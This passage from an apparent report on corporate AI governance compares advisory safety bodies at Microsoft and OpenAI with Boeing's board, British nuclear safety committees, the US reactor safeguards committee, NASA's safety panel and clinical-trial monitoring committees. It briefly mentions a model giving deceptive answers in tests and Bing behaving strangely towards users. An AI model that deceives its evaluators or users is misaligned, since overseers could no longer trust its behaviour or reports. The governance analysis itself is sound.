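A year later Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, described two refusals in more detail. A California police force had wanted face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras, and Microsoft feared that errors would lead police to question innocent women and people from minorities. The company had also declined to put the technology on cameras across the capital of a country that the advocacy group Freedom House did not consider free. Reuters reported that Smith cited human rights concerns. Aether's advice may have been decisive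 in these cases, but the public evidence does not connect it to them.

It is unclear how important Aether is now, or whether the committee still advises on individual customers. Microsoft created an Office of Responsible AI in 2019 to write internal rules and handle sensitive cases. By 2024 the company's annual transparency report described Aether's researchers mainly as keeping the programme up to date with new problems, which is closer to research than to judging sales.

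In February 2025, Microsoft wrote a *Frontier Governance Framework* for its most powerful models, separate from OpenAI's later document of the same name. Under Microsoft's framework, staff send test results and a recommendation on deployment to the executive officers responsible for AI governance. Those officers or their delegates make the final decision. Microsoft is clearer than Google DeepMind about who decides, though its framework does not give Aether a vote.

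### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI also shared a Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to do more than advise. The two companies set up its procedures in 2021 to examine powerful OpenAI models before release. Microsoft needed this because it was putting the models into its own products, including the search engine Bing.

In June 2024 The New York Times published an account by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had begun testing a new version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. The board had not approved the test. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the test after reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop the wider launch.

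Microsoft at first denied this. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, the company confirmed that some small tests had mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. It acknowledged that the board had not reviewed these tests beforehand, but said the board had approved them later.

OpenAI's directors did not hear of the test from the company's leadership either. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that an employee stopped one of them leaving a long board meeting and asked whether they knew about the breach. Altman had not mentioned it in the meeting.

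The tests were small, and nobody has shown that they caused serious harm. But they show that a power of approval has little effect if the people running a test do not ask for approval. Approval after the fact could not protect the users in India, who had already tried the model. It is also awkward for the reviewers, because refusing would mean declaring a finished test improper. The SSC would have the same difficulty with a release that OpenAI failed to report to it.

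### When advisers and executives disagree

In the safety policies it published before the 2023 British AI summit, Microsoft wrote that certain capabilities triggered a review by the Deployment Safety Board before release. Shaw spoke of approval when answering The New York Times. The word "review" alone does not show whether the board could block a release.

The sections of Anthropic's policy on Risk Reports and governance use "consult" or a related word twice. The company consults the board when it selects outside reviewers, and the board consults the trust when it changes the policy. In each case, a body other than the one consulted has the power to approve, so its opinion prevails. The policy does not require that body to answer, record or publish the objections it overrules. Google DeepMind's framework requires approval but does not specify which council gives it or whether anyone can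 overrule a refusal.

Sharma proposes that anyone who overrides a pause in such cases should put their name to the decision and record the reasons before the release, so that a chief executive cannot "proceed first and explain later". Anthropic's ordinary procedure does not meet this standard, because the board and the trust receive the decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. Adding the rule would take the company very little time, as the Risk Report already contains the reasons and the same people would only have to send it earlier.

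He also proposes that companies work out in advance what a 90-day delay would cost. In its first amendment, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing, and many of those bills would continue during a pause. A trustee or director who asks for three more months of testing is more likely to get them if the finance department has already planned for the delay.

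## Boeing's board and what company law asks of directors

AI developers rarely require anyone to record why they overruled a safety adviser, but company law already gives directors a reason to keep such a record. The best example is Boeing, which is a Delaware corporation, as are Anthropic and OpenAI's business. A Delaware court has described in detail what Boeing's directors discussed, and failed to discuss, around the time of two fatal crashes.

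A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused new flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide, and Boeing put the economic harm at more than $20 billion.

Shareholders sued the directors on Boeing's behalf, so any damages would go to the company. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law, let the main claim proceed. At that stage she had to accept the shareholders' factual allegations as true. The case never went to trial, so nobody tested those allegations against the directors' testimony.

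According to those allegations, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for airplane safety before the crashes, although several American airlines had one. The audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk. The board set aside no regular time for safety, and no rule required managers to report on it. Employees' warnings about the MAX reached managers but not the board. After the Lion Air crash, the directors did not confer until 23 November, more than three weeks later, in an optional phone call. They accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe, and in February, a month before the second crash, they put off an investigation of their own.

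### The duty to set up a reporting system and heed it

The duty at issue goes back to a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company whose employees had paid doctors for referring patients. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure important information reaches them. He also made liability very hard to establish by requiring a "sustained or systematic" failure of oversight, and he approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing.

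Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors can breach the duty by failing to set up any reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it. In both cases shareholders must show bad faith, which roughly means that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness is not enough, and the charters of most large Delaware companies exempt directors from paying damages for it.

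Until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019, judges quickly dismissed nearly all claims that directors had failed to oversee their company. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker in Texas, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company made little besides ice cream, so the Delaware Supreme Court called food safety "mission critical". Yet the board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing food safety and no process that required managers to report on it. Managers had known of positive listeria tests for years, but the board's minutes did not mention them. Blue Bell replied that it had followed federal food rules. The court thought this did not show that the directors themselves had tried to monitor food safety.

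Zurn applied the same reasoning to Boeing and did not accept the MAX's certification by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a defense for the directors. She also thought the Lion Air crash was a warning the directors could not leave to management.

An advisory committee helps directors meet the first half of this duty, because its meetings and reports are evidence that a system exists. The committee doesn't have to be good, because courts ask whether directors made a good-faith effort. A company could probably satisfy them with four perfunctory meetings a year, which sociologists would call symbolic compliance. The second half is harder to meet through formalities alone, because a committee that does its work will sometimes produce warnings, and directors then have to act on them.

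### The settlement

The parties settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million. Insurance covered all of it, according to The D&O Diary's *Boeing Air Crash Derivative Lawsuit Settles for $237.5 Million* (2021). The shareholders' lawyer, Joel Friedlander, defended relying on insurance at the settlement hearing (Delaware Court of Chancery, *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court*, 2022). He said the directors had $550 million of cover, more than the most likely defendants owned, and that demanding even a symbolic sum from one of them would have ended the talks.

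Friedlander also conceded that the claim about the years before the first crash would have been "very difficult" to prove, because the shareholders would have had to show that better oversight, started in time, would have kept the flawed aircraft from being sold. He thought they had a stronger case about the months between the crashes, when the directors already had a warning. That ignored warning probably mattered more in the negotiations than the lack of a committee, which stood out in the court's opinion.

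Boeing also agreed to change how it is governed. *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a page by Lieff Cabraser, one of the shareholders' law firms, lists a five-year programme with an ombudsperson for employees' safety concerns and a requirement for at least three directors with relevant expertise. The chief aerospace safety officer must report to the board's safety committee.

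### The Aerospace Safety Committee

That committee was already two years old. In April 2019, a month after the second crash, a temporary committee of directors began reviewing how Boeing designs aircraft. The board adopted its recommendations, and Boeing (2019) announced a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee in September. Its first chairman, the retired admiral Edmund Giambastiani, was one of the directors the shareholders sued.

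Boeing responded to one of the worst failures of board oversight in recent American history with an advisory committee. Boeing says on its website that the committee "oversees and ensures" the safety of its products, but under the *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2025), the committee reviews the company's safety programmes and, "where appropriate", makes recommendations to the board. It cannot stop a delivery or ground an aircraft under the charter, and the board does not have to respond to it.

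Boeing's safety committee is well equipped, though. It has at least three independent directors and can hire outside experts at Boeing's expense. The chief engineer and the chief aerospace safety officer must make sure that every meeting covers significant safety events since the last one. They and several other officials can also speak to the committee in closed session. OpenAI has published no comparable rules for its Safety and Security Committee.

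### What changed at Boeing

Congress ordered an outside review of Boeing's safety culture after the crashes. The experts, chosen by the FAA, read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and held over 250 interviews. Their February 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, describes a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the company. Many employees did not know the purpose of Boeing's safety culture programme. Some doubted that they could report problems without retaliation, and managers who set salaries might also investigate safety reports.

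The panel did find improvements. Boeing had reorganised the unit of about 1,000 employees who inspect and approve work on the FAA's behalf. This left managers fewer opportunities to punish them for inconvenient findings, but managers could still do so through pay or furlough rankings. Boeing counted how many employees completed its safety training but did not measure whether they had learned anything. Product safety made up only about 4% of executives' annual bonus for 2022, although the safety committee advises on that part of their pay.

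While the panel was still at work, on 5 January 2024, a door plug covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX about six minutes after take-off. Workers had not put back four bolts after a repair. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, concluded in *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* that Boeing's safety management system had been inadequate for the previous two years. It asked the FAA for another independent review of Boeing's safety culture in *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*.

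It would be unfair to blame the committee for the four missing bolts, since neither investigation set out to judge it and Boeing might have done worse without it. But the evidence suggests that new reporting lines at the top take years to affect what a mechanic feels able to report, if they do at all. The charter requires the directors to review the "submissions process" of Boeing's portal for employees' concerns twice a year, but does not require them to read any of the concerns.

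The FAA has since regained some confidence in Boeing. In July 2026 it let the company resume certifying all its own 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, because inspectors from both sides had been reaching similar results (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). But Boeing had also paid the FAA a fine that year (Reuters, 2026, *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations*). When the FAA proposed the fine, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed one of the company's inspectors to approve a MAX that the inspector had found non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule.

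### When advice protects directors and when it counts against them

Under section 141(e) of Delaware's company law, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on reports from employees, board committees or outside experts. They must reasonably believe an outside expert is competent in the matter, and the company must have chosen that person with reasonable care. The protection fails if the directors did not actually rely on the advice, or if the problem was so obvious that no expert's opinion could excuse missing it.

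Suppose an AI developer's safety committee writes in March that a model's protections are too weak and recommends a month's delay. The board approves the release in April, and in June criminals use the model to shut down a hospital network. The directors could have cited the committee's advice in their defense if it had recommended release. Because it recommended delay, their defense depends largely on whether the board's minutes show that they considered the advice and had reasons for rejecting it.

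If the minutes show that the directors read the recommendation, questioned the committee and the engineers, and decided that a narrower release would be safe enough, they would probably win a shareholder lawsuit. Delaware judges rarely second-guess an informed decision by directors with no personal stake in it, even a bad one, and the directors could say that they relied on the engineers rather than the committee. If the minutes show that the board received the recommendation but didn't discuss it, the recommendation becomes evidence that the directors knew of the danger and did nothing.

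In 2019 the Court of Chancery similarly let shareholders sue the directors of Clovis Oncology, a drug company, for ignoring reports showing that managers were inflating a cancer drug's results by breaking the trial's own rules. The shareholders did not have to prove that the board lacked a reporting system, because the directors had received the reports.

Delaware law therefore imposes something like a weak duty to respond. Directors may reject any recommendation, but they are much safer from liability if they can show why. The incentive to give reasons is weaker for a chief executive who decides alone. But since a 2023 ruling about McDonald's, officers have also had a duty to pass serious warnings upwards, at least within their own area of responsibility.

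### The right to inspect company records

Outsiders know about the optional phone call only because Boeing's shareholders had a right to inspect the company's records. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders do this for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing, if they have a credible basis for suspecting it. Boeing handed over more than 44,000 documents, about 630,000 pages. The shareholders based their complaint on these documents, and the court published the most important parts in its opinion.

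Boeing had produced so many documents that Zurn could reasonably infer that a safety discussion missing from them had never taken place. The law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) concluded from the case that boards should document their safety oversight in a form they can show to shareholders.

Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Shareholders can now usually obtain minutes, papers that went to the board or its committees for a decision, and a few other formal records, but seldom emails. If a company kept no minutes, a court can order it to produce the closest equivalent. Shareholders of an AI developer could therefore probably obtain a safety recommendation made to a board committee. They may not be able to obtain one that a group of employees made to the chief executive, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does, unless a lawsuit gets far enough for the court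 to order wider disclosure.

### Should the advice bind?

People usually defend non-binding advice by arguing that whoever answers for a decision should make it. Shareholders can sue directors or vote them out, but they can do neither to a professor on an outside council. This is a good reason to deny such a council a veto, but a poor reason to deny one to a board committee, whose members are directors with the same duties as their colleagues. Boeing's board could let its safety committee hold back an aircraft, much as OpenAI's committee can hold back a model. Directors can also be less accountable than they seem, given that insurers paid the whole Boeing settlement.

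Advisers may also speak more freely when they cannot block a decision. The alleged pressure on Boeing's inspector supports this, because the company needed that inspector's approval. Managers could have overruled someone who only gave advice. But the pressure was also a sign that the inspector's judgement counted, and it gave the FAA something to punish. An adviser whom managers ignore faces less pressure but also has less effect on the aircraft.

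The law may be a bigger threat to frankness. If a written warning can become evidence, a director may prefer to hear it by phone, and a cautious company may route it through its lawyers in the hope of keeping it confidential. *Marchand* and the Boeing ruling give directors a reason to keep records, since in both cases the judges counted missing records against them. But the rulings are much less effective when a board already has many quarterly safety reports on file, because nobody would notice that a single alarming memo was missing. A rule that all recommendations must be in writing would help, though some advisers would then choose their words in case they were read in court.

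Finally, outside experts don't know the whole business. They may not see how a delay would affect customers, or that the old product is more dangerous than the new one. Boeing's directors, however, knew too little about safety, which is why the settlement requires some of them to understand aircraft or product safety. A temporary hold would use both kinds of knowledge. The experts could stop a release for two weeks if the evidence was too weak, and the board could then hear from them and decide.

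### Public benefit corporations

Most of this also applies to Anthropic and to OpenAI's business, which are both public benefit corporations. Delaware's ordinary company law applies to them except where the rules for public benefit corporations differ, so their directors also need a reporting system, may rely on experts, and must open certain records to shareholders.

The main difference is that their directors must balance profit against the public interest, although OpenAI's may weigh only the mission when they decide on safety. The law protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in it and did not choose something that no sensible person would approve. This makes it legally safer for them to delay a profitable model, but it equally protects a decision to release one. A board that never read its safety committee's advice would find it harder to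 claim it was informed.

Only shareholders can sue the directors for neglecting the public purpose, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

The oversight duty may also be harder to apply to AI than to aircraft or ice cream. Delaware courts have mostly enforced it where a company broke the law, and have been reluctant to enforce it where a company took a bad business risk. Aviation and food have long had detailed safety rules. For AI, the Californian law that can penalise a developer for breaking its own published framework may give shareholders a similar starting point for a claim.

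OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation, which has no shareholders. If the company's shareholders demanded records, as Boeing's did, they might get what the committee sent to the company's board, but not the committee's own minutes.

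## Advisory safety committees in nuclear power and spaceflight

The safety committees at British nuclear sites, like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, can advise but not decide. Britain's nuclear regulator receives their records within 14 days of every meeting, whereas shareholders usually see a safety committee's records only after something has gone wrong. An operator that rejects a committee's advice has to explain its decision to the regulator, which can stop the operator's work.

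### Condition 13 of the British nuclear site licence

Nobody may run a nuclear power station in Britain without a site licence. The standard licence has 36 conditions, and breaking one is a criminal offence. Condition 13 requires a nuclear safety committee. Its current text appears in the *Technical Inspection Guide*, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) updated for its inspectors in March 2026. This text matches ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) in substance, so the rules have been stable for at least nine years.

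The operator must refer certain matters to the committee "for consideration and advice". Other licence conditions specify some of these matters, and ONR can add anything on the site that affects safety. ONR expects the list to include safety cases and the most safety-significant changes to the plant. It also wants the committee to consider issues beyond individual proposals, such as staffing, outsourcing and the operator's safety culture.

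The committee needs at least seven members, including one who is independent of the operator. Its quorum is five, including at least one independent member. The operator appoints the members but must send their names, qualifications and work history to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and must remove anyone ONR objects to. The operator's employees, directors, contractors and consultants do not count as independent. Its retired staff can, but not as the only independent member.

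The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation must approve a nuclear safety committee's charter before the committee can be formed, and any change to the charter before it takes effect. OpenAI, by contrast, could drop the monthly safety report to its board by publishing a new version of its own framework.

After each meeting the operator sends ONR a full and accurate record of the discussion, including any advice. If it intends to reject any of that advice, even in part, it must notify ONR "as soon as practicable" and give its reasons. Unusually for a duty to respond, this one begins as soon as the operator intends to reject the advice. ONR may therefore hear about the disagreement while there is still time to act, although the condition does not oblige the operator to wait for ONR's reaction.

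Suppose a power station's directors want to run an ageing cooling pump for two more years. The committee thinks the pump could fail and advises replacing it this summer. The directors disagree, and condition 13 doesn't prevent them from keeping the pump. But they have to write to ONR, whose inspectors can compare the directors' reasons with the committee's minutes. If the inspectors find the committee more convincing, they can use powers under other conditions, including one that lets ONR order the operator to shut down an operation.

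The committee in this example has no formal authority, but it gives information to ONR, which does. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an informed principal can overrule the agent. Here the directors are the principal, and they also have to persuade ONR, which has more power than they do, that they were right to overrule the committee. Most of the effect probably comes before anyone writes a letter, because directors who expect to have to justify their decision to ONR have a reason to replace the pump or bring the committee better evidence.

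ONR says the committee's charter must not require it to "agree, endorse or approve" anything, since this could undermine its advisory role. The operator remains responsible for safety, and directors who could point to a committee's approval might feel less responsible. ONR does allow the committee to advise that a safety case is inadequate and recommend that the operator reject it.

The guide also defines advice, which OpenAI's published rules do not. A comment is advice if ignoring it could seriously harm nuclear safety, immediately or later, or lead the operator to break a licence condition. The operator may reject lesser comments without notifying ONR. This spares inspectors many letters about trivial matters, but it also makes the notification rule easy to evade. A chair who wanted to avoid a dispute could record a serious warning as a point for further thought, although ONR would still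 receive the minutes and might notice the warning there.

ONR expects the board or senior management to record its reasons for rejecting advice and share them with the committee's chair, who passes them on to the members. The operator's annual review of the site should also summarise the year's advice and what the operator did in response. Inspectors apply these expectations with judgement, so they are less binding than the condition itself.

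The arrangement has weaknesses. Six of seven members can be people whose careers depend on the operator, and ONR admits that checking the paperwork will not necessarily show whether a committee is effective. Condition 13 does not require anyone to publish the committee's minutes or the operator's reasons for rejecting its advice. Public examples of operators formally rejecting advice are hard to find, perhaps because they rarely do it or because the letters stay between the operator and ONR.

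### A warning about a reactor near Detroit

The American Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) owes much of its legal position to a 1956 letter that the government ignored. A company led by Detroit Edison wanted to build an experimental fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked the committee for its opinion. On 6 June the committee replied that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public.

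The commission issued a construction permit in August anyway, and did not publish the letter. It argued that the company would still have to prove the reactor safe before receiving a licence to operate it. This was reasonable, since a reactor can't melt down while it is still being built, and the Supreme Court later upheld the permit. But refusing a licence is much harder once a company has spent years and a lot of money on the plant. An AI developer that trains a model first and asks for safety advice just before release puts its advisers in a similar position.

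Commissioner Thomas Murray told Congress about the committee's doubts. In 1957 Congress wrote the committee into the Atomic Energy Act, required it to review applications to build and operate power reactors, and made its reports on those applications public. The commission still decided whether to approve applications, but it could no longer keep the committee's advice on them secret.

The reactor was finished. In October 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt. The committee had complained about missing evidence and had not predicted this fault, so the accident does not prove it right.

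### How the American committee works

The committee now advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses American reactors. According to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, the committee is independent of the agency's staff and reports directly to the commissioners, who appoint its members. Most of its meetings are open, and anyone may ask to make a statement. Its letters usually go to the NRC's chairman, and senior staff normally answer them in writing.

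The committee does some of its work in closed sessions. In July 2026 it wrote to the chairman about a plan to rewrite much of the country's reactor licensing rules. The letter, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), mentions several closed subcommittee sessions before the full committee took up the plan with NRC staff.

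The committee can improve a design without blocking it. In March 2020 it pointed out a possible flaw in NuScale's small reactor. Boron in the reactor's water absorbs neutrons and helps keep the reactor shut down. After some accidents, water with too little boron might flow back into the core and restart the nuclear reaction. NuScale changed the design so that more boron would mix into the returning water. In July the committee supported approval but warned that operators could still push low-boron water into the core while recovering from an accident. That view would have been harder to express if the committee could only vote yes or no.

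### The American duty to respond

The NRC also has a narrow formal duty to respond. Under the NRC regulation *Participation by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, the committee may recommend that the commission start work on a new safety rule. The commission must reply in writing within 90 days and give its reasons if it declines or defers. It then publishes the recommendation and the reply together.

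This duty came out of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. President Carter's commission on the accident wanted the committee to have the power to start a rulemaking. According to an NRC paper on the recommendation, the committee agreed with the general idea but thought that the agency would start a rulemaking as a matter of course when the committee recommended one. The paper proposed a rule requiring the agency to answer the committee "on the public record" within a reasonable time, such as 30 days.

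The NRC staff drafted a procedure that gave the commission 30 days to respond to the committee, and the committee approved it. According to an NRC transcript, the commissioners adopted the rules on the committee's role by three to one in the final vote. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky opposed only the paragraph requiring the commission to respond. The regulation now gives the commission 90 days.

The wording leaves the commission some room to avoid giving reasons. Its reply must state whether it will implement, study or defer the recommendation, but the commission must give reasons only if it declines or defers. It can therefore meet the deadline by promising to study the recommendation, and the regulation sets no date for finishing the study. The duty to reply also covers only recommendations for new rules, so it would not have applied to a letter like the one in 1956.

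Even so, a published reply lets outsiders compare the advice with the answer and judge the agency against both. OpenAI's reply to its Nonprofit Commission would not have met this standard, because its three paragraphs neither accepted nor rejected any of the commission's advice.

### The order to shrink the committee

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reduce the committee's staff and functions to the minimum that the law requires. The White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* also requires the committee to focus its reviews of permits and licences on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. The administration wanted faster licensing. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2023) had already recommended narrowing the scope and depth of the committee's reviews.

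The committee survived, and in January 2026 it had a new chairman, Greg Halnon, a new member and ten meetings scheduled for the year, according to the NRC (2026). By the autumn it was working under the narrower instructions, and on 16 October it reported on a plan for four gas-cooled reactors at Long Mott in Texas. NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026), which the agency's staff completed that month, describes the committee's report as covering the "unique, novel, and noteworthy" topics. The staff recommended that the commission make the safety findings needed for a construction permit.

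The president's order says an issue has to be novel *or* noteworthy, while the staff's phrase is "novel *and* noteworthy". Read literally, the staff's phrase would exclude a serious problem with familiar equipment. The accident at Three Mile Island, for example, involved a stuck valve in a conventional reactor. The difference may just be loose drafting.

The NRC has now written the cuts into its regulations. In the spring, its *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* listed the planned rule as a "rescission" of the committee's functions. When it announced the rule on 12 November, the agency described it as a way to focus the committee's expertise "where it matters most". In a statement carried by Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), Halnon supported the rule and said it reflected the committee's mission.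 The agency published the rule on 17 November, and Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) called it a "cut".

The committee will no longer automatically review applications to extend the life of existing reactors. Gayed (2026) welcomed the change in an investment newsletter, *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, counting 85 upcoming renewals and calling the committee a bottleneck. But he reports that the NRC estimates a saving of 87.5 hours of review per renewal, or about two weeks' work for one person. The review may delay an applicant by longer than that, since the committee meets ten times a year. For all 85 renewals, the saving is about 7,400 hours, compared with 73,100 hours from ending the committee's three-yearly reviews of the NRC's safety research.

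The second loss seems more serious to anyone who worries about problems not yet on anyone's agenda. Gayed also reports that the committee will need the commission's approval to begin its own general reviews, and that the rule cuts back the 90-day procedure. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant objections lead the NRC to withdraw it. The public can comment until 17 December.

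The committee's fate depended largely on where each of its powers was written down. An executive order cannot repeal the Atomic Energy Act, so the committee still exists and must still review new power reactors in public. Its other tasks rested on the NRC's own regulations, which the NRC could change. The powers of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rest entirely on a document that OpenAI can rewrite. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is somewhat more secure because it is part of the company's agreement with California, which can end only if both sides consent.

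### NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel

In January 1967, a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal. The next year, Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to advise NASA's administrator (NASA, 2026). The panel can inspect and recommend, but it can't stop a launch.

The panel's weakness became obvious with the space shuttle. In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, who had recently chaired the panel, told Congress he had "never been as concerned" about the shuttle's safety. He worried mainly about later flights, because NASA was postponing repairs and improvements to save money. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth and all seven astronauts died. A piece of insulating foam had damaged the shuttle's wing during launch.

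Days later, The New York Times reported that NASA had removed five of the panel's nine members before the accident. Some of those removed thought the agency had wanted to suppress their criticism. NASA said it had changed the panel's charter to bring in new people. Whichever account is right, the agency could replace most of its safety advisers without having to justify it to anyone.

In August 2003, the investigators of the Columbia accident criticised NASA's safety advisory panel for having had little influence on the shuttle programme. All nine members resigned in September, which allowed the agency to rebuild the panel. Axon's advisers, by contrast, resigned to protest against a decision.

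The criticism was a little unfair to the committee. Blomberg's warning was too general to lead anyone to the foam, but a committee that can only advise will look ineffective whenever the person it advises doesn't listen, however good its members are.

Since the Columbia accident, Congress has required the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to report every year to Congress as well as to NASA's administrator on the agency's safety management and culture, and on whether NASA has followed the accident investigators' recommendations, according to NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP)*. The panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) cites a 2005 law as the basis for this duty. An administrator can still reject the panel's advice, but Congress, which sets NASA's budget, will read about the problem.

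The panel's February 2026 report criticised conditions that NASA only partly controls. Budget cuts were reducing the agency's staff to its smallest size since 1960, according to SpaceQ's summary, *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. NASA was also buying more spaceflight as a service from private companies, which made it less clear who was accountable for safety. The panel wanted NASA to adjust how it buys these services and to strengthen its oversight, according to Military Aerospace's *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*. The panel also praised the agency's leaders for their dedication in a turbulent period.

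Part of that message was effectively for Congress, since NASA needs its funding to hire people. Brian Babin's response, quoted in the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Chairman Babin Commends Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel’s 2025 Annual Report*, was friendly and general. He called for Congress, NASA and industry to "strengthen accountability" and manage risk responsibly.

NASA answers the panel's formal recommendations in writing, and the panel tracks which ones remain open. In its report for 2021, the panel urged NASA to run Artemis, its programme to return astronauts to the Moon, as one programme under a single accountable manager. Congress required an office of that kind in August 2022, and NASA opened it in March 2023. Other people had also criticised how NASA managed Artemis, so the change can't be credited to the panel alone. But the panel's reporting duty had put the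 recommendation before Congress, which, unlike the panel, could make it binding.

### How far the comparison with AI developers goes

The two American bodies advise public agencies. The NRC decides whether to license companies' reactors and loses no profit if it refuses. NASA is more like an AI developer because it builds and flies the spacecraft its advisers review, but it depends on Congress for its money. Neither agency could keep its safety advisers' work as private as a company can.

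The British committee is the closest parallel. It advises a private business about the business's own dangerous equipment, and most of its members can be employees. If OpenAI added one or two independent experts to its Safety Advisory Group, the group's membership would be much like the committee's. The difference would be in what happens when the chief executive disagrees with the advisers.

For condition 13 to work as well in AI, someone would have to receive the minutes, understand them and be able to act on them. ONR has the legal power to shut an operation down and inspectors who understand reactors. California's attorney general has part of this role for OpenAI under their agreement, but an office without specialists would mostly just file the Safety and Security Committee's minutes.

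The definition of advice would be harder to apply to AI. Nuclear engineers can often agree on whether a worn pump threatens safety because they understand well how pumps fail. AI experts disagree about how much a model's deceptive answers in a test reveal about its later behaviour. A developer could use that disagreement to argue that a warning was only an opinion and did not need to go to the regulator. Reporting every rejected recommendation would probably be safer, at least at first, even though some reports would be unnecessary.

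A more practical objection is that an advisory committee may be too slow for AI development. A reactor may run for 60 years, whereas a developer may release several models in one, and a committee that can advise only at a formal meeting might delay an urgent repair. Under Condition 13, the operator can already prepare a faster procedure for urgent safety proposals, show it to the committee and get ONR's approval in advance. The full committee then considers the matter at the earliest opportunity. ONR's guide limits the procedure to real safety emergencies and rules it out for "operational or commercial convenience". A developer could use such a procedure to withdraw a faulty update overnight, but not to release a new model early because a competitor had just released one.

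## Data monitoring committees in clinical trials

A data monitoring committee follows a clinical trial while it is running and recommends whether to continue, change or stop it. The sponsor, the company or public body responsible for the trial, decides. Sponsors usually follow the advice, partly because the committee has normally seen results that they have not.

This record is good partly because the advice is often easy to follow. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), the most frequent recommendation is to continue the trial as planned. But some recommendations are harder to follow. *Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention*, by DeMets, Furberg and Friedman, presents nine trials in which the treatment appeared to harm patients, and eight of them ended early.

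American public agencies began using data monitoring committees in the 1960s, because people who had designed a trial could not be expected to judge its early results objectively. Drug companies began using them more widely in the 1990s. US rules require a committee only for certain emergency research on patients who cannot consent, though the FDA strongly recommends one whenever participants risk death or serious illness. These committees are separate from the FDA's advisory committees, which advise the agency on matters such as drug approvals.

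### Who sees the results

Suppose a company is testing a heart drug on 3,000 patients, half of whom get a placebo, and after a year more patients have died in one group than in the other. If the company knew which group, it might start recruiting healthier patients or stop the trial when the results favored the drug, and nobody could trust the final result. The company therefore leaves the comparison to the committee and stays "blinded" until the trial ends.

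The sponsor usually appoints the members, mostly doctors and at least one statistician. The FDA wants them to have no other role in the trial and, apart from their pay for this work, no continuing financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors. It also usually considers people with well-known strong views on the treatment unsuitable. An AI developer would have trouble filling a safety committee under this last rule, because many suitable candidates have well-known strong views on AI.

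All members should agree to a written charter before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient joins. The charter sets out the committee's questions, the recommendations it may make, its meeting schedule and the data it will see. FDA also wants the charter to cover how members can be removed or the committee disbanded, and how FDA will learn that this has happened and why. NASA did not give its safety panel this protection before the Columbia accident.

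Data monitoring committees meet in open and closed sessions. In the open session, the sponsor's staff can discuss recruitment, dropouts and late paperwork with the members. Only the members and an independent statistician attend the closed session, where they compare the treatment groups. The statistician prepares the figures but has no vote, and preferably works for neither the sponsor nor the committee. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, depends on briefings from the company it oversees.

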